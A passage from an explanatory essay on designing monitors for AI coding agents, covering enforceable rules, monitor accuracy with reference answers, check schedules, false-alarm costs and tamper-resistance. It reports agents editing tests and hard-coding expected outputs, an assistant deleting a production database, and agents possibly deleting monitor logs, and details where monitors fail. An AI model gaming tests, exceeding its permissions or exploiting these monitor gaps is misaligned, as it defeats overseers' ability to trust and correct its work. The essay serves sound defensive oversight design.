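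In 21,120 runs, including some with altered plans or none, agents that solved the problem had generally followed the standard plan more closely. But a poor plan did more harm than no plan, and an agent can alter a test while still completing all four stages. The grading instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) explicitly exclude the plan's quality and the final result, and they treat extra actions as harmless unless these replace a planned one. Liu and colleagues' score penalises extra actions, so an agent would lose marks for also running the program's existing tests. A company that adopts a plan as its criterion has to decide whether to penalise extra actions.

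*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), by largely the same researchers, describes a monitor that also looks for departures from normal work. If an agent spends many steps in a row searching through files, the monitor sends it advice but lets it carry on, because some faults need a long search. It blocks an agent from submitting an untested repair. This seems the right way to use a baseline, since unusual behavior is weak evidence of a problem. A limit that 99% of ordinary traces stay under will flag about 1,000 of the company's jobs every day even if nothing is wrong. And if the agent was already altering tests during the month that supplied the baseline, altered tests will look normal.

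### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor that works by watching a run and stopping it. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows within a finite number of steps, after which nothing the system does can put it right. In symbols, let *G* be the set of acceptable runs, and let *s*[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of a run *s*. *G* is a safety property if, for every run *s* outside *G*:

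there is an *i* such that *s*[..*i*] followed by *t* is outside *G*, for every continuation *t*

The reason lies in what the monitor can know:

1. It watches one run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own.
2. It cannot see the future, and the run may end at any moment. If the steps so far are unacceptable as they stand, the monitor has to stop the run, even if later steps would have made it acceptable. An enforceable rule therefore cannot let a run recover from an unacceptable beginning.
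3. Whenever it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every unacceptable run must therefore have an unacceptable beginning.

The criterion "The agent never edits a test file" passes because the steps up to the first edit are enough to show a violation. If the agent first edits a test file at step 212, the first 212 steps show that it broke the rule, even if it restores the file later. A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can stop the run at step 212.

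A monitor cannot enforce the criterion "the agent eventually reports every error." Suppose the agent notices an error at step 100 and has not reported it by step 5,000. It could still report it at step 5,001, and the same is true however long the monitor waits. The monitor must either stop a run that might have complied or keep waiting and never enforce the criterion. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an equivalent example for agents that handle money, the criterion that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation.

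The usual remedy is to set a deadline. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that turns written instructions for agents into checkable rules, includes rules that require an agent to meet an obligation before it releases its work. "The agent reports every error it has found before it submits the repair" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by holding back the submission. A deadline in minutes would be weaker because, as Schneider points out, a monitor cannot stop time from passing. It could detect a missed deadline but not prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later extended the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. The company's monitor can block a submission, but it can only observe a sentence in the trace, because the agent has already written it.

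The requirement to judge each run on its own also rules out criteria about influence, such as "The patient's sex must not affect the diagnosis." Whether one value affects another depends on what would have happened in other runs, as Schneider explains using the example of information flow. No monitor can enforce the diagnosis rule exactly from a single trace, however complete, which is another reason to vary the input and compare the answers.

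A criterion must be a safety property, but the monitor must also be able to recognise the forbidden act in every form it can take. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file, and warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system. The company has the same problem with "edits a test file", but can largely avoid it by checking whether the files' contents have changed instead of listing the commands that could change them.

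For other acts, only a fallible judge can decide whether they have happened. Ray contrasts a daily limit on payments, which software can check exactly by adding them up, with a ban on emailing private information, which requires someone to decide what is private. Identifying "code that only appears to work" also requires this kind of judgement. A judge with fixed information making a single decision can reduce misses only so far before false blocks increase. Rewording the criterion or combining several judges cannot get past that limit unless it adds information.

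### What happens when the monitor knows the answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test of whether giving a monitor the right answer helps it. Three leading models each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and wrote their solutions in numbered steps. The resulting 237 traces contained no planted errors.

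The researchers labelled whether each trace's final answer was right and, separately, where its first error occurred. They defined the first error as the earliest step that contains a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Omitting a proof is not an error, nor is trying an approach and abandoning it, but a false claim made during the attempt is. If step 2 gives the wrong height for a fall and a different mistake in step 7 makes the final answer wrong, the label is step 2. Annotators therefore don't have to judge which mistake mattered most.

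Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two language models labelled all 237, one proposing each label and the other challenging it. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 traces had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

Eight monitors read the traces under several conditions. They ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model, to Claude Fable 5.

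| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| The whole trace | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The trace and an answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The trace and an answer described as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 41.8% |

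About a third of the rise from 0.637 to 0.796 came from fewer false alarms, as the share of sound traces that the monitors passed rose from 0.655 to 0.757. The rest came from catching more errors in traces with wrong answers, where recall rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, recall fell by 0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence that the answer helped the monitors find these errors. The monitors' prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

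The overall score can be misleading. A program that checked only the final answer, and flagged every trace where it differed from the reference, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888. The best monitor without the answer, Fable 5, scored 0.844. Yet the program would miss all 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained an error.

The researchers then kept the traces fixed and swapped the reference answers. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they gave seven of the monitors the trace's own wrong answer and described it as correct. Flagging was 0.659 lower than with the true answer and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier found the exact first error without a reference answer. The monitors passed 98 of these (55%) when given the false answer and two when given the true one.

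The reverse swap was almost as damaging. When the monitors checked 50 sound traces against a false answer, the flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a sound step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Stronger monitors were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed traces with no reference and 19% with the false one.

When the monitor read one step at a time, without the conclusion, it performed slightly worse than when it read the whole trace. It couldn't see later steps, and a flag on any step counted as a flag on the whole trace, so long traces had more chances to set off a false alarm. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound traces in this condition. This is a reason for caution about monitors that have to act before the agent finishes, but because several things changed at once, the result doesn't show how much reading early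 hurt performance by itself.

The 24 traces with a right answer and an error are limited evidence, because the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. In one of those, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency would go up or down, and the model gave the right direction after reasoning about the amplitude instead. The other 22 contained mistakes that the model repaired, errors in side remarks, or slips that did not affect the result. A company might not care about most of these. The swapped answers are stronger evidence, because the same reasoning got different verdicts depending on the reference.

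### When the reference is wrong

References can also be false by accident. While preparing the questions, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of them and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective.

For the coding agent, the tests act as the reference answers. Suppose the correct total on the bill is 20.00, but whoever wrote the test put 19.99 by mistake. A monitor that relies on the test may flag a correct program and find an imaginary fault in its reasoning. The opposite error, accepting a faulty program, may be more common. Code that just returns the fixed number the test expects will pass, which gives a monitor that sees the result a reason to accept it.

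A bad test can encourage the behaviour that the criterion forbids. *EvilGenie* included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. The three agents wrote the expected outputs into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts on these problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the others. For some of the nine problems, there was hardly any other way to pass.

The company should therefore have the monitor record a verdict on the trace and the code before it receives the test results. The company can then give the results to a second reader and send disagreements to an engineer. Letting one monitor revise its own verdict is less safe. In the physics study, monitors given the correct answer withdrew many false alarms, but also some correct flags on traces whose answers were right.

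### Vague wording and strict wording

Many criteria define a term but set no threshold for applying it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a content policy that clearly defines "harmful" but leaves open what is harmful enough to remove. A language model applying such a policy has to choose an interpretation, and the people who wrote the policy may never learn which one the model chose.

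Different models can interpret the same criteria differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The questions were designed to set one value against another, so agreement on routine cases would probably be higher.

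Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the wording of a safety policy while keeping the agents' behaviour fixed. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one, for example changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Almost all of these went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy. But rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed verdicts. The worst case was moving an exception from the middle of the policy to the front, which changed 9.1% of one model's verdicts on top of those that changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

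A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. Its verdicts still differed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical prompts, so careful wording would not make it fully consistent. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes changed 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts across the judges, though some of those changes may have been ordinary variation. It would be sensible to keep the criteria's revision history out of the monitor's prompt.

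Strict wording makes criteria easier to apply but also easier to satisfy in useless ways. Schneider notes that stopping extra runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that blocked every job would enforce "never edits a test file" perfectly. A less extreme mistake would be to forbid any change in the test folder, because the standard repair plan requires the agent to write a new test that reproduces the fault. If 30% of acceptable jobs put one in that folder, the rule would add as many as 29,700 false alarms a day.

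Engineers can find such problems by comparing two versions of the rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has a language model invent short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate the other. Given "must not edit a test" and "must not weaken a test", the model might describe an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a test's comments. The engineers then have to say which verdict they want, and they can include their answer in the criterion.

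Large sets of rules need more than examples. The policy in *Tether* (2026), a system that enforces formal rules on agents, has 24 rules and many exemptions, so mistakes are easy to overlook. Users can state a guarantee that the policy should provide. A language model then tries to write a computer-checked proof that no permitted sequence of actions violates the guarantee, or to find a sequence that does. This can show that the rules don't provide the guarantee, but people still have to choose the right guarantee.

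### Agreement between annotators

To measure a monitor's recall, engineers have to label departures themselves, and the labels are only as good as the criterion they apply. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The researchers dropped two further questions, about coherence and the type of error, because nearly all the answers fell into one or two categories.

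Disagreement of this kind limits how good a monitor can appear. Suppose each annotator is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If two annotators agree 86% of the time, each one's accuracy, *r*, is about 0.92. A monitor that made no mistakes would then match a single annotator's labels only 92% of the time, and a higher score might mean it had learned that annotator's habits. Taking the majority label from three such annotators raises accuracy to about 98%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who misread a criterion in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

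Raw agreement, like plain accuracy, is misleading when departures are rare. If two engineers each flagged 1% of jobs at random, they would agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random engineers would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.42 for the three models judging OpenAI's rules. It was 0.99 when Liu and colleagues had two people and a program sort 320 agent actions into the stages of the repair plan. Raters can agree much more easily on whether an action edits the program than on whether an answer respects a principle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that models agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was culturally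 sensitive.

The company needs its own engineers' labels even after it has rewritten a criterion until its monitors agree on it, because models can agree on a reading that people did not intend. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this kind of rewriting with five models as judges. They found the clauses that the judges disagreed about most and had another model clarify them. On a set of news summaries, a measure of agreement between the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set beforehand.

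If engineers can't agree on a criterion, the company should rewrite it before trying to improve the monitor. The engineers should label a sample separately, discuss the cases where they differed, add a rule for each, and label a fresh sample. In the physics pilot, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat ideas a model tried and abandoned, and the rule on exploration came from those discussions.

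### Who may change the criteria

A small change to the wording of the criteria can alter thousands of verdicts a day, so editing them amounts to changing the monitor. In Schneider's model of access control, only someone who holds the control right over an object can grant others access to it. The agent should not have this right over the criteria, and its software should not be able to write to the file that contains them.

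People also have reasons to loosen a criterion. A more lenient one would mean less work for the engineers who review flags and fewer delays for the team that runs the agent. It therefore seems best to let anyone propose a change but require approval from someone outside both groups.

The company could keep its records as Han and Kim did in their experiment. They fixed their rules in a dated version before the judges saw any evaluation data, sealed the final wording with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text), and listed every later change with its date and the stage the work had reached. The company could also have the monitor apply the old and new wording to the same set of labelled jobs before any change takes effect, even one meant only to improve the style. The approver would then look at every verdict that changed. Recall figures from before and after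 a change are not directly comparable, so each figure should be labelled with the version of the criteria used.

### The company's criterion, rewritten

Schneider recommends writing a large policy as several simple ones, each with its own check, and rejecting a run if any check fails. The company's sentence is easy to split this way.

The original was "The agent must not alter the tests used to judge its work or write code that only makes a program appear to work."

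The checkable version has four rules:

1. **Existing tests.** Every test file present when the job starts must have the same contents when it ends, unless an engineer approved the change in writing beforehand. Software compares the files and flags any difference, including a deletion. The agent may add new test files.
2. **Hidden tests.** The repaired program must pass a set of tests that the agent has not seen. A failure sends the job to an engineer, who decides whether it is a departure, an honest mistake or a faulty test.
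3. **Fixed outputs.** The code must not return a stored answer for a particular test input in place of computing it, unless the program's specification gives that value as a constant. The monitor reads the code and the raw trace before it sees any test results, and quotes the lines that led to a flag. An idea that the agent considered and dropped is not a departure.
4. **Reporting.** Before it submits a repair, the agent must list every test that still fails and every test it believes to be wrong. The software holds back a submission that has no list, and compares the list with the test results and the trace.

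Under these rules, changing 19.99 to 20.00 in the billing test is a departure no matter what the agent wrote about it. If the agent concludes that the test is wrong, it can say so under the reporting rule. Applying the rule on fixed outputs still requires judgement. A program that looks up postage rates in a table also returns stored answers, and the engineers will have to label enough cases like that to find out whether they agree on them.

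## Setting how often to read and when to raise a flag

The company's four rules define a departure, but they don't specify when to look for one or how strong the evidence must be before the monitor delays a repair.

### How late a flag can come

A flag is useful as long as it arrives before the harm becomes permanent. The coding agent works on a copy of the customer's program, so an altered test does no damage until the company releases the repair, and one reading at the end can catch it in time. An agent with access to live systems leaves less time to catch a problem. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant that wiped a start-up's production database in July 2025, during a migration that was meant to be routine. A flag one step after the deletion would have been too late to prevent it and useful only to the investigators.

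A monitor can run in line, with the agent waiting for each verdict, or alongside the agent while it keeps working. In-line checks can prevent an action, but 20 two-second checks add 40 seconds to a job. Running the monitor alongside adds almost no delay, but an agent that writes 50 tokens a second will write another 100 before a two-second check finishes.

Anthropic's coding tool mixes the two approaches. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project must wait for the classifier's verdict. Edits inside the project go ahead unchecked because people can review them later through version control. The coding company could likewise let its monitor read while the agent works and make only the final submission wait.

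### Snapshots

Some monitors look at only small parts of a trace, as Anthropic did when it explained 50 tokens from each transcript in its audit of Opus 4.6. If a monitor takes a snapshot every *k* tokens, its chance of catching a departure that lasts *d* tokens is:

min(1, *d*/*k*) × recall

Recall here is the chance that the reader recognises a departure when the snapshot lands on one. Suppose the agent's decision to change the expected value takes 40 tokens and recall is 80%. Snapshots every 1,000 tokens would catch the decision 3.2% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the company would need a snapshot every 40 tokens, or 500 per trace. That is practical for a probe but would take a lot of compute for a language model.

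The formula assumes that the position of the departure is independent of the schedule. If the agent runs its tests about every 1,000 tokens and thinks about altering them just afterwards, a fixed schedule might land on that moment every time or never. Random positions avoid this but leave uneven gaps. With an average spacing of *k* tokens, the chance that at least one snapshot lands on a passage of *d* tokens is about 1 − e^(−*d*/*k*). For a passage as long as the average gap, that is 63%, compared with 100% on a fixed schedule. A good compromise is to pick one random position within each block of *k* tokens.

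### The cost of rereading

A monitor that rereads everything so far will not skip a passage, but a longer interval between readings means it reads a departure from the criteria later. With a reading every 1,000 tokens, the delay is 500 tokens on average and 1,000 at most. At 50 tokens a second, those delays are 10 and 20 seconds.

Frequent rereading is expensive because the early part of the trace goes through the reader again and again. For a trace of *L* tokens:

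tokens read = *k* + 2*k* + … + *L* = *L*(*L* + *k*) / 2*k*

A monitor that rereads a 20,000-token trace from the start every 1,000 tokens reads 210,000 tokens in total, compared with 20,000 if it reads the trace once at the end. At 100,000 jobs a day, that is 21 billion tokens daily, more than ten times what the agent writes. Rereading every 500 tokens nearly doubles the total, to 410,000 tokens per trace.

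Caching removes most of this expense. The numbers a typical language model computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can save them and process only the new text at each reading. If a saved token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the 20 readings cost as much as 39,000 new tokens. The saved numbers are valid only while the text before them stays the same, so the criteria should come first, then the growing trace, and then the request for a verdict.

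A monitor can also read only the newest 1,000 tokens each time, perhaps with a short summary of the rest. This takes about as much compute as reading the whole transcript once, but the monitor can miss a departure from the criteria if the evidence is spread across distant passages. For example, the agent might list the expected outputs at token 3,000 and build them into a lookup table at token 15,000, and each passage might look fine on its own.

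### A monitor that reads every paragraph

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that runs alongside the model and reads its raw traces. It checks the trace at every paragraph break, or after 512 tokens if no break has come. At each check, a second language model receives the problem and all the reasoning so far but judges only the newest step. It is instructed not to flag guesses or questions. If it finds an error, the software halts the model.

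On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash took 0.86 times as long with the monitor as without it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the saving to early halts. The ratio combines the time monitoring adds with the time saved by not finishing some answers, so it doesn't show how much monitoring delays a sound trace. School problems also need far less reasoning than a software repair. A monitor that checks every 100 tokens without caching would have to process about two million tokens for one of the coding agent's traces.

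### Intervals that adapt

A monitor could read more often when a job is going badly. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 software repair problems. Its monitor was meant to help the agent succeed, so the results apply only indirectly to detecting misconduct.

They first tried fixed intervals. On the 155 problems the agent had failed without help, it solved 23.9% with a check every 3 steps and 14.2% with a check every 15. On problems it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent checks there mostly wasted tokens.

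Cadence starts with a check after 5 steps. If the agent is doing reasonably well, the monitor adds advice and lengthens the interval by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step, makes the agent write another, and resets the interval to 5. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, this raised the success rate from 17% to 42.3%. A simpler monitor that gave advice every 5 steps reached 34%.

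Most of that advantage over the simpler monitor seems to come from being able to discard a step. When the researchers kept both kinds of response but fixed the interval at 5, the success rate was 42.0%, almost the same as with the adaptive schedule, which used about 15% fewer tokens. A fixed interval of 3 reached 45.7%, though the difference from the adaptive schedule could be due to chance.

Lengthening the interval between checks while things go well could be a poor choice for the coding company. In the billing job, the agent changed the test only after a long and honest search for the fault, when checks on such a schedule might be least frequent.

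### How false alarms pile up

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags acceptable text 1% of the time and the checks are independent, a monitor that checks each trace 20 times will flag about 18% of clean traces (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep false alarms to 1% of clean traces, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.05%.

Checks that reread the same trace are not independent, since 95% of the text read at the twentieth check was also read at the nineteenth. The true share of correct traces that get flagged will therefore usually lie between 1% and 18%, and the company has to measure it on whole traces. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured it this way for their monitor, which flagged 2.07% of correct traces in one collection and 5.75% in another.

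Frequent checking can also make recall look better than it is. A monitor that flags 18% of clean traces at random will also flag about 18% of bad ones without detecting anything. To separate luck from detection, Felicia and colleagues recorded the step at which each agent first broke the rules and counted a flag as timely if it came at that step or within the next three. A set of 847 search patterns flagged 86% of bad runs, but only 23% of those flags were timely, about what random timing would produce. On average, the patterns flagged a run five steps before the first violation. A language model reading the same runs flagged 95% of them, and 89% of its flags were timely. The runs were generated for the benchmark and were tidier than real logs, so the language model might do worse in practice.

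A monitor can require several checks to agree before it raises a flag, but it will then catch fewer problems. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, compared rules for combining lookups in three sources. Flagging a citation when any source lacked it caught 83.5% of the invented ones but also flagged 72.9% of the real ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked it caught 25.1% of the invented ones and flagged 4.9% of the real ones.

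Another approach is to keep a running score and flag the trace when the score passes a threshold. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied a score that rose when a coding agent ran into trouble and lost half its excess every 150 seconds. With a second or less between actions, the score barely faded, and all 20 recorded runs ended in a near-constant alarm. With 60 seconds between actions, it passed the threshold in only one run. The same monitor could therefore raise a near-constant alarm on a fast machine but rarely raise one on a machine that waits for slow tests.

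Counting by steps avoids this. One standard method, called CUSUM, updates a score *g* after each step:

*g* = max(0, previous *g* + *e* − 0.1)

Here *e* is 1 if the step contained an error and 0 otherwise, and the monitor flags the run when the score *g* reaches the threshold of 1. Two errors with up to eight clean steps between them raise a flag, however long the steps take. Because the score can stay above the threshold and trigger repeated flags, the monitor should flag the run only when the score crosses the threshold, and reset after the score has fallen well below it. In Modgil's tests, a trigger of this kind fired at most three times per run, but its timing did not match when people would have stepped in.

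### Rare departures and false flags

The company's first trial showed that precision falls as departures become rarer. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the company's jobs is a departure, and the engineers have raised the threshold so that recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Of the 100,000 jobs in a day, 100 are departures, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Precision is 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%.

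When bad cases are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it scores well in tests. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) guards against it by scoring monitors as if 8% of cases were bad. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that just meets this standard wrongly flags about 2.8% of good cases. If only 1 case in 1,000 were bad, it could wrongly flag only about 0.03%.

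*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the share of bad runs affects detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a random bad run above a random acceptable one 87.9% of the time, but when 2% of runs were bad, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% were bad, only 0.4% of its alerts were true.

Precision also depended on the kind of acceptable runs in the test. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard cases that resembled attacks. The company's test set, like the examples used to fit a probe, should therefore include jobs where the agent considers cheating and decides against it.

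### Adding a second reader

A second, more careful reader can check the flags before an engineer does. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 72 of the 80 true flags remain, along with about 50 of the 999 false ones. Precision rises from 7.4% to 59%, and engineers have 122 flags to check instead of 1,079. Overall recall falls to 72%, because both readers must now flag a departure before an engineer sees it.

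The second reader can be expensive, because it sees only about 1% of the jobs. If it costs 100 times as much per trace as the first, the pair costs about 2% of what it would cost to have the second reader read everything. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), running a cheap model before an expensive one saves money only if the share of cases the cheap model settles is larger than its cost divided by the expensive model's cost. Each case the cheap model passes on also has to wait for two calls. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which using an activation probe as the first reader kept most of a language model's performance at little more than the cost of the probe alone.

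These gains depend on the two readers making different mistakes. Suppose half of the 999 false flags come from programs with legitimate lookup tables, such as postage rates, and both readers mistake these for stored answers. The second reader would keep all of those and 5% of the rest, leaving about 525 false flags and a precision of 12%. If it repeated all of the first reader's mistakes, it would remove no false flags. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore recommends a second reader that uses another provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. It treats two prompts to the same model as one detector with extra delay.

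Anthropic's results suggest that reasoning can correct many of a model's hasty mistakes, even when the same model does the reasoning. Its auto mode checks actions in two stages, which use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt, and the second reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and the two together 0.4%, so the second stage kept only about 5% of the false flags. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, so it kept about 89% of the true flags. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

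A poor first reader can also do harm if it can both flag and clear cases on its own. Felicia and colleagues ran their search patterns first and passed only the uncertain steps to the language model. The combination flagged 76% of bad runs and 44% of clean ones, compared with 95% and 6% for the language model alone.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Suppose that checking a flag takes $30 of an engineer's time, that holding the repair costs the customer $10, and that a departure which reaches the customer costs *M*. If the probability of a departure is *p*, passing the job costs *pM* on average and flagging it costs $40. The monitor should flag the job when:

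*p* > 40 / *M*

With *M* at $2,000, the threshold is 2%, so it can make sense to flag a job that is very probably fine. The threshold applies to a probability, but a language model's stated confidence of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance. Engineers can check this by labelling a sample of jobs at each score and counting the departures.

The same costs can be used to compare whole arrangements. The looser threshold below comes from the company's first trial, with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. The figures assume 100 departures a day and exclude the cost of running the readers.

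| Arrangement | Missed | Flags to check | Daily cost if a miss costs $2,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 10 | 2,088 | $103,520 | $283,520 |
| Strict threshold | 20 | 1,079 | $83,160 | $443,160 |
| Strict threshold, second reader | 28 | 122 | $60,880 | $564,880 |
| Loose threshold, second reader | 19 | 181 | $45,240 | $387,240 |

With a second reader, the first should use the loose threshold, as Anthropic did when it tuned its first stage. If a miss costs more than about $8,500, the company is better off dropping the second reader and having engineers check every flag.

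The company also needs enough engineers to review the flags. At ten minutes each, 2,088 flags a day would take 348 hours, the full-time work of more than 40 people, while 181 would take about 30 hours. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee a system. If engineers start to skim the flags, the actual recall falls below the figure in the table.

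### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is to log the flag and let the job continue. This suits weak evidence, such as an unusually long trace. It is also a safe way to try out a new threshold, since engineers can see what it flags before it delays any work.

Pausing the job prevents harm but requires a default for when nobody responds. The company's software should hold the repair until someone does. When Claude Code runs with no user to ask, it ends the process if its classifier has blocked too many actions.

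Asking a person works best when it happens rarely. Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests under manual approval, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted, and suggests that the classifier leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. An engineer at the coding company should therefore get a short queue of flags, each quoting the suspicious passage.

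The monitor can also reject a step and let the agent try again, as auto mode does. This makes false alarms less disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 independent checks has a 33% chance of at least one false block, and ending the session each time would make the tool hard to use.

Retries also give a bad repair more chances to pass. If the agent submits a forbidden repair three times and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time, there is a 49% chance that at least one attempt gets through. Auto mode limits this by stopping the agent and calling in a person after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. The coding company could be stricter and keep the first flag attached to the job, so an engineer sees it even if a later attempt passes.

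The right response also depends on the rule. If the agent submits a repair without its list of failing tests, the software can send it back. A changed test file is certain evidence, so the software can reject the submission and restore the file without asking anyone. A suspected fixed output requires judgement, so it should wait for an engineer. Stopping the agent mid-job makes sense only if it might do something that discarding its copy of the program would not undo.

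## Protecting a software monitor from tampering

The monitor's flag can hold back a repair only if it reaches the company's software unaltered. Anyone who could edit the criteria, delete a verdict or switch the monitor off could get a bad repair through without having to disguise it.

### Who might tamper

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sorts possible adversaries by role as well as capability, because different people may train, deploy, modify and use a model. Four parties matter most for the coding agent.

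| Possible tamperer | What they could reach |
|---|---|
| An outsider | Whatever a stolen account can change. Even without one, a customer's files become part of what the agent and the monitor read. |
| The operator (staff who run the agent) | By default, everything: recorded traces, criteria, the monitor's code, verdicts and logs |
| The developer of the agent's model | The trace before the company receives it, and what training leads the model to write. If the same developer supplies the monitor, its code and verdicts too. |
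| The coding agent, through its tools | The trace as it writes it, and any file or program that its account can change |

Tampering doesn't require malice. Busy staff might loosen a threshold for a week and forget to restore it. An agent could also delete a monitor's logs while tidying up, as Gemini did with test files in *EvilGenie*.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use and judged none of them adequate against a state-level organisation that deploys the model itself. Even a much weaker operator can forge any record if it controls every machine and key, so some of the evidence has to be kept outside its control. Ansari also supports keeping the monitor separate from the agent, because further training can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it.

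### The reference monitor of 1972

The standard design for a program that must resist its own users comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders out, but Anderson's main concern was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs, which is much the same access a coding agent has.

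Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. "Reference" here means such an attempt, and has nothing to do with the reference criteria. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It always runs. If the checks stop for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
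2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being able to prove it correct.

A Honeywell system of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the operating system acted for the user. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check. Anderson also warned against relying on teams that try to break in, because if they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

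A language-model monitor can meet the first requirement if the company's software releases no repair without a verdict and treats a missing verdict as a flag. The software must also cover any helper agents that the coding agent starts, because an unrecorded helper would leave a gap like Honeywell's. The monitor can nearly meet the second requirement if it runs where the coding agent has no access and other software regularly compares the monitor's files with an approved copy.

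It can't meet the third because, as with the Sizewell argument, nobody can show that a language model is free of faults. The monitor's input also includes text that the agent wrote, which can influence a language model's verdict even when nobody has altered the model.

### A small program at the gate

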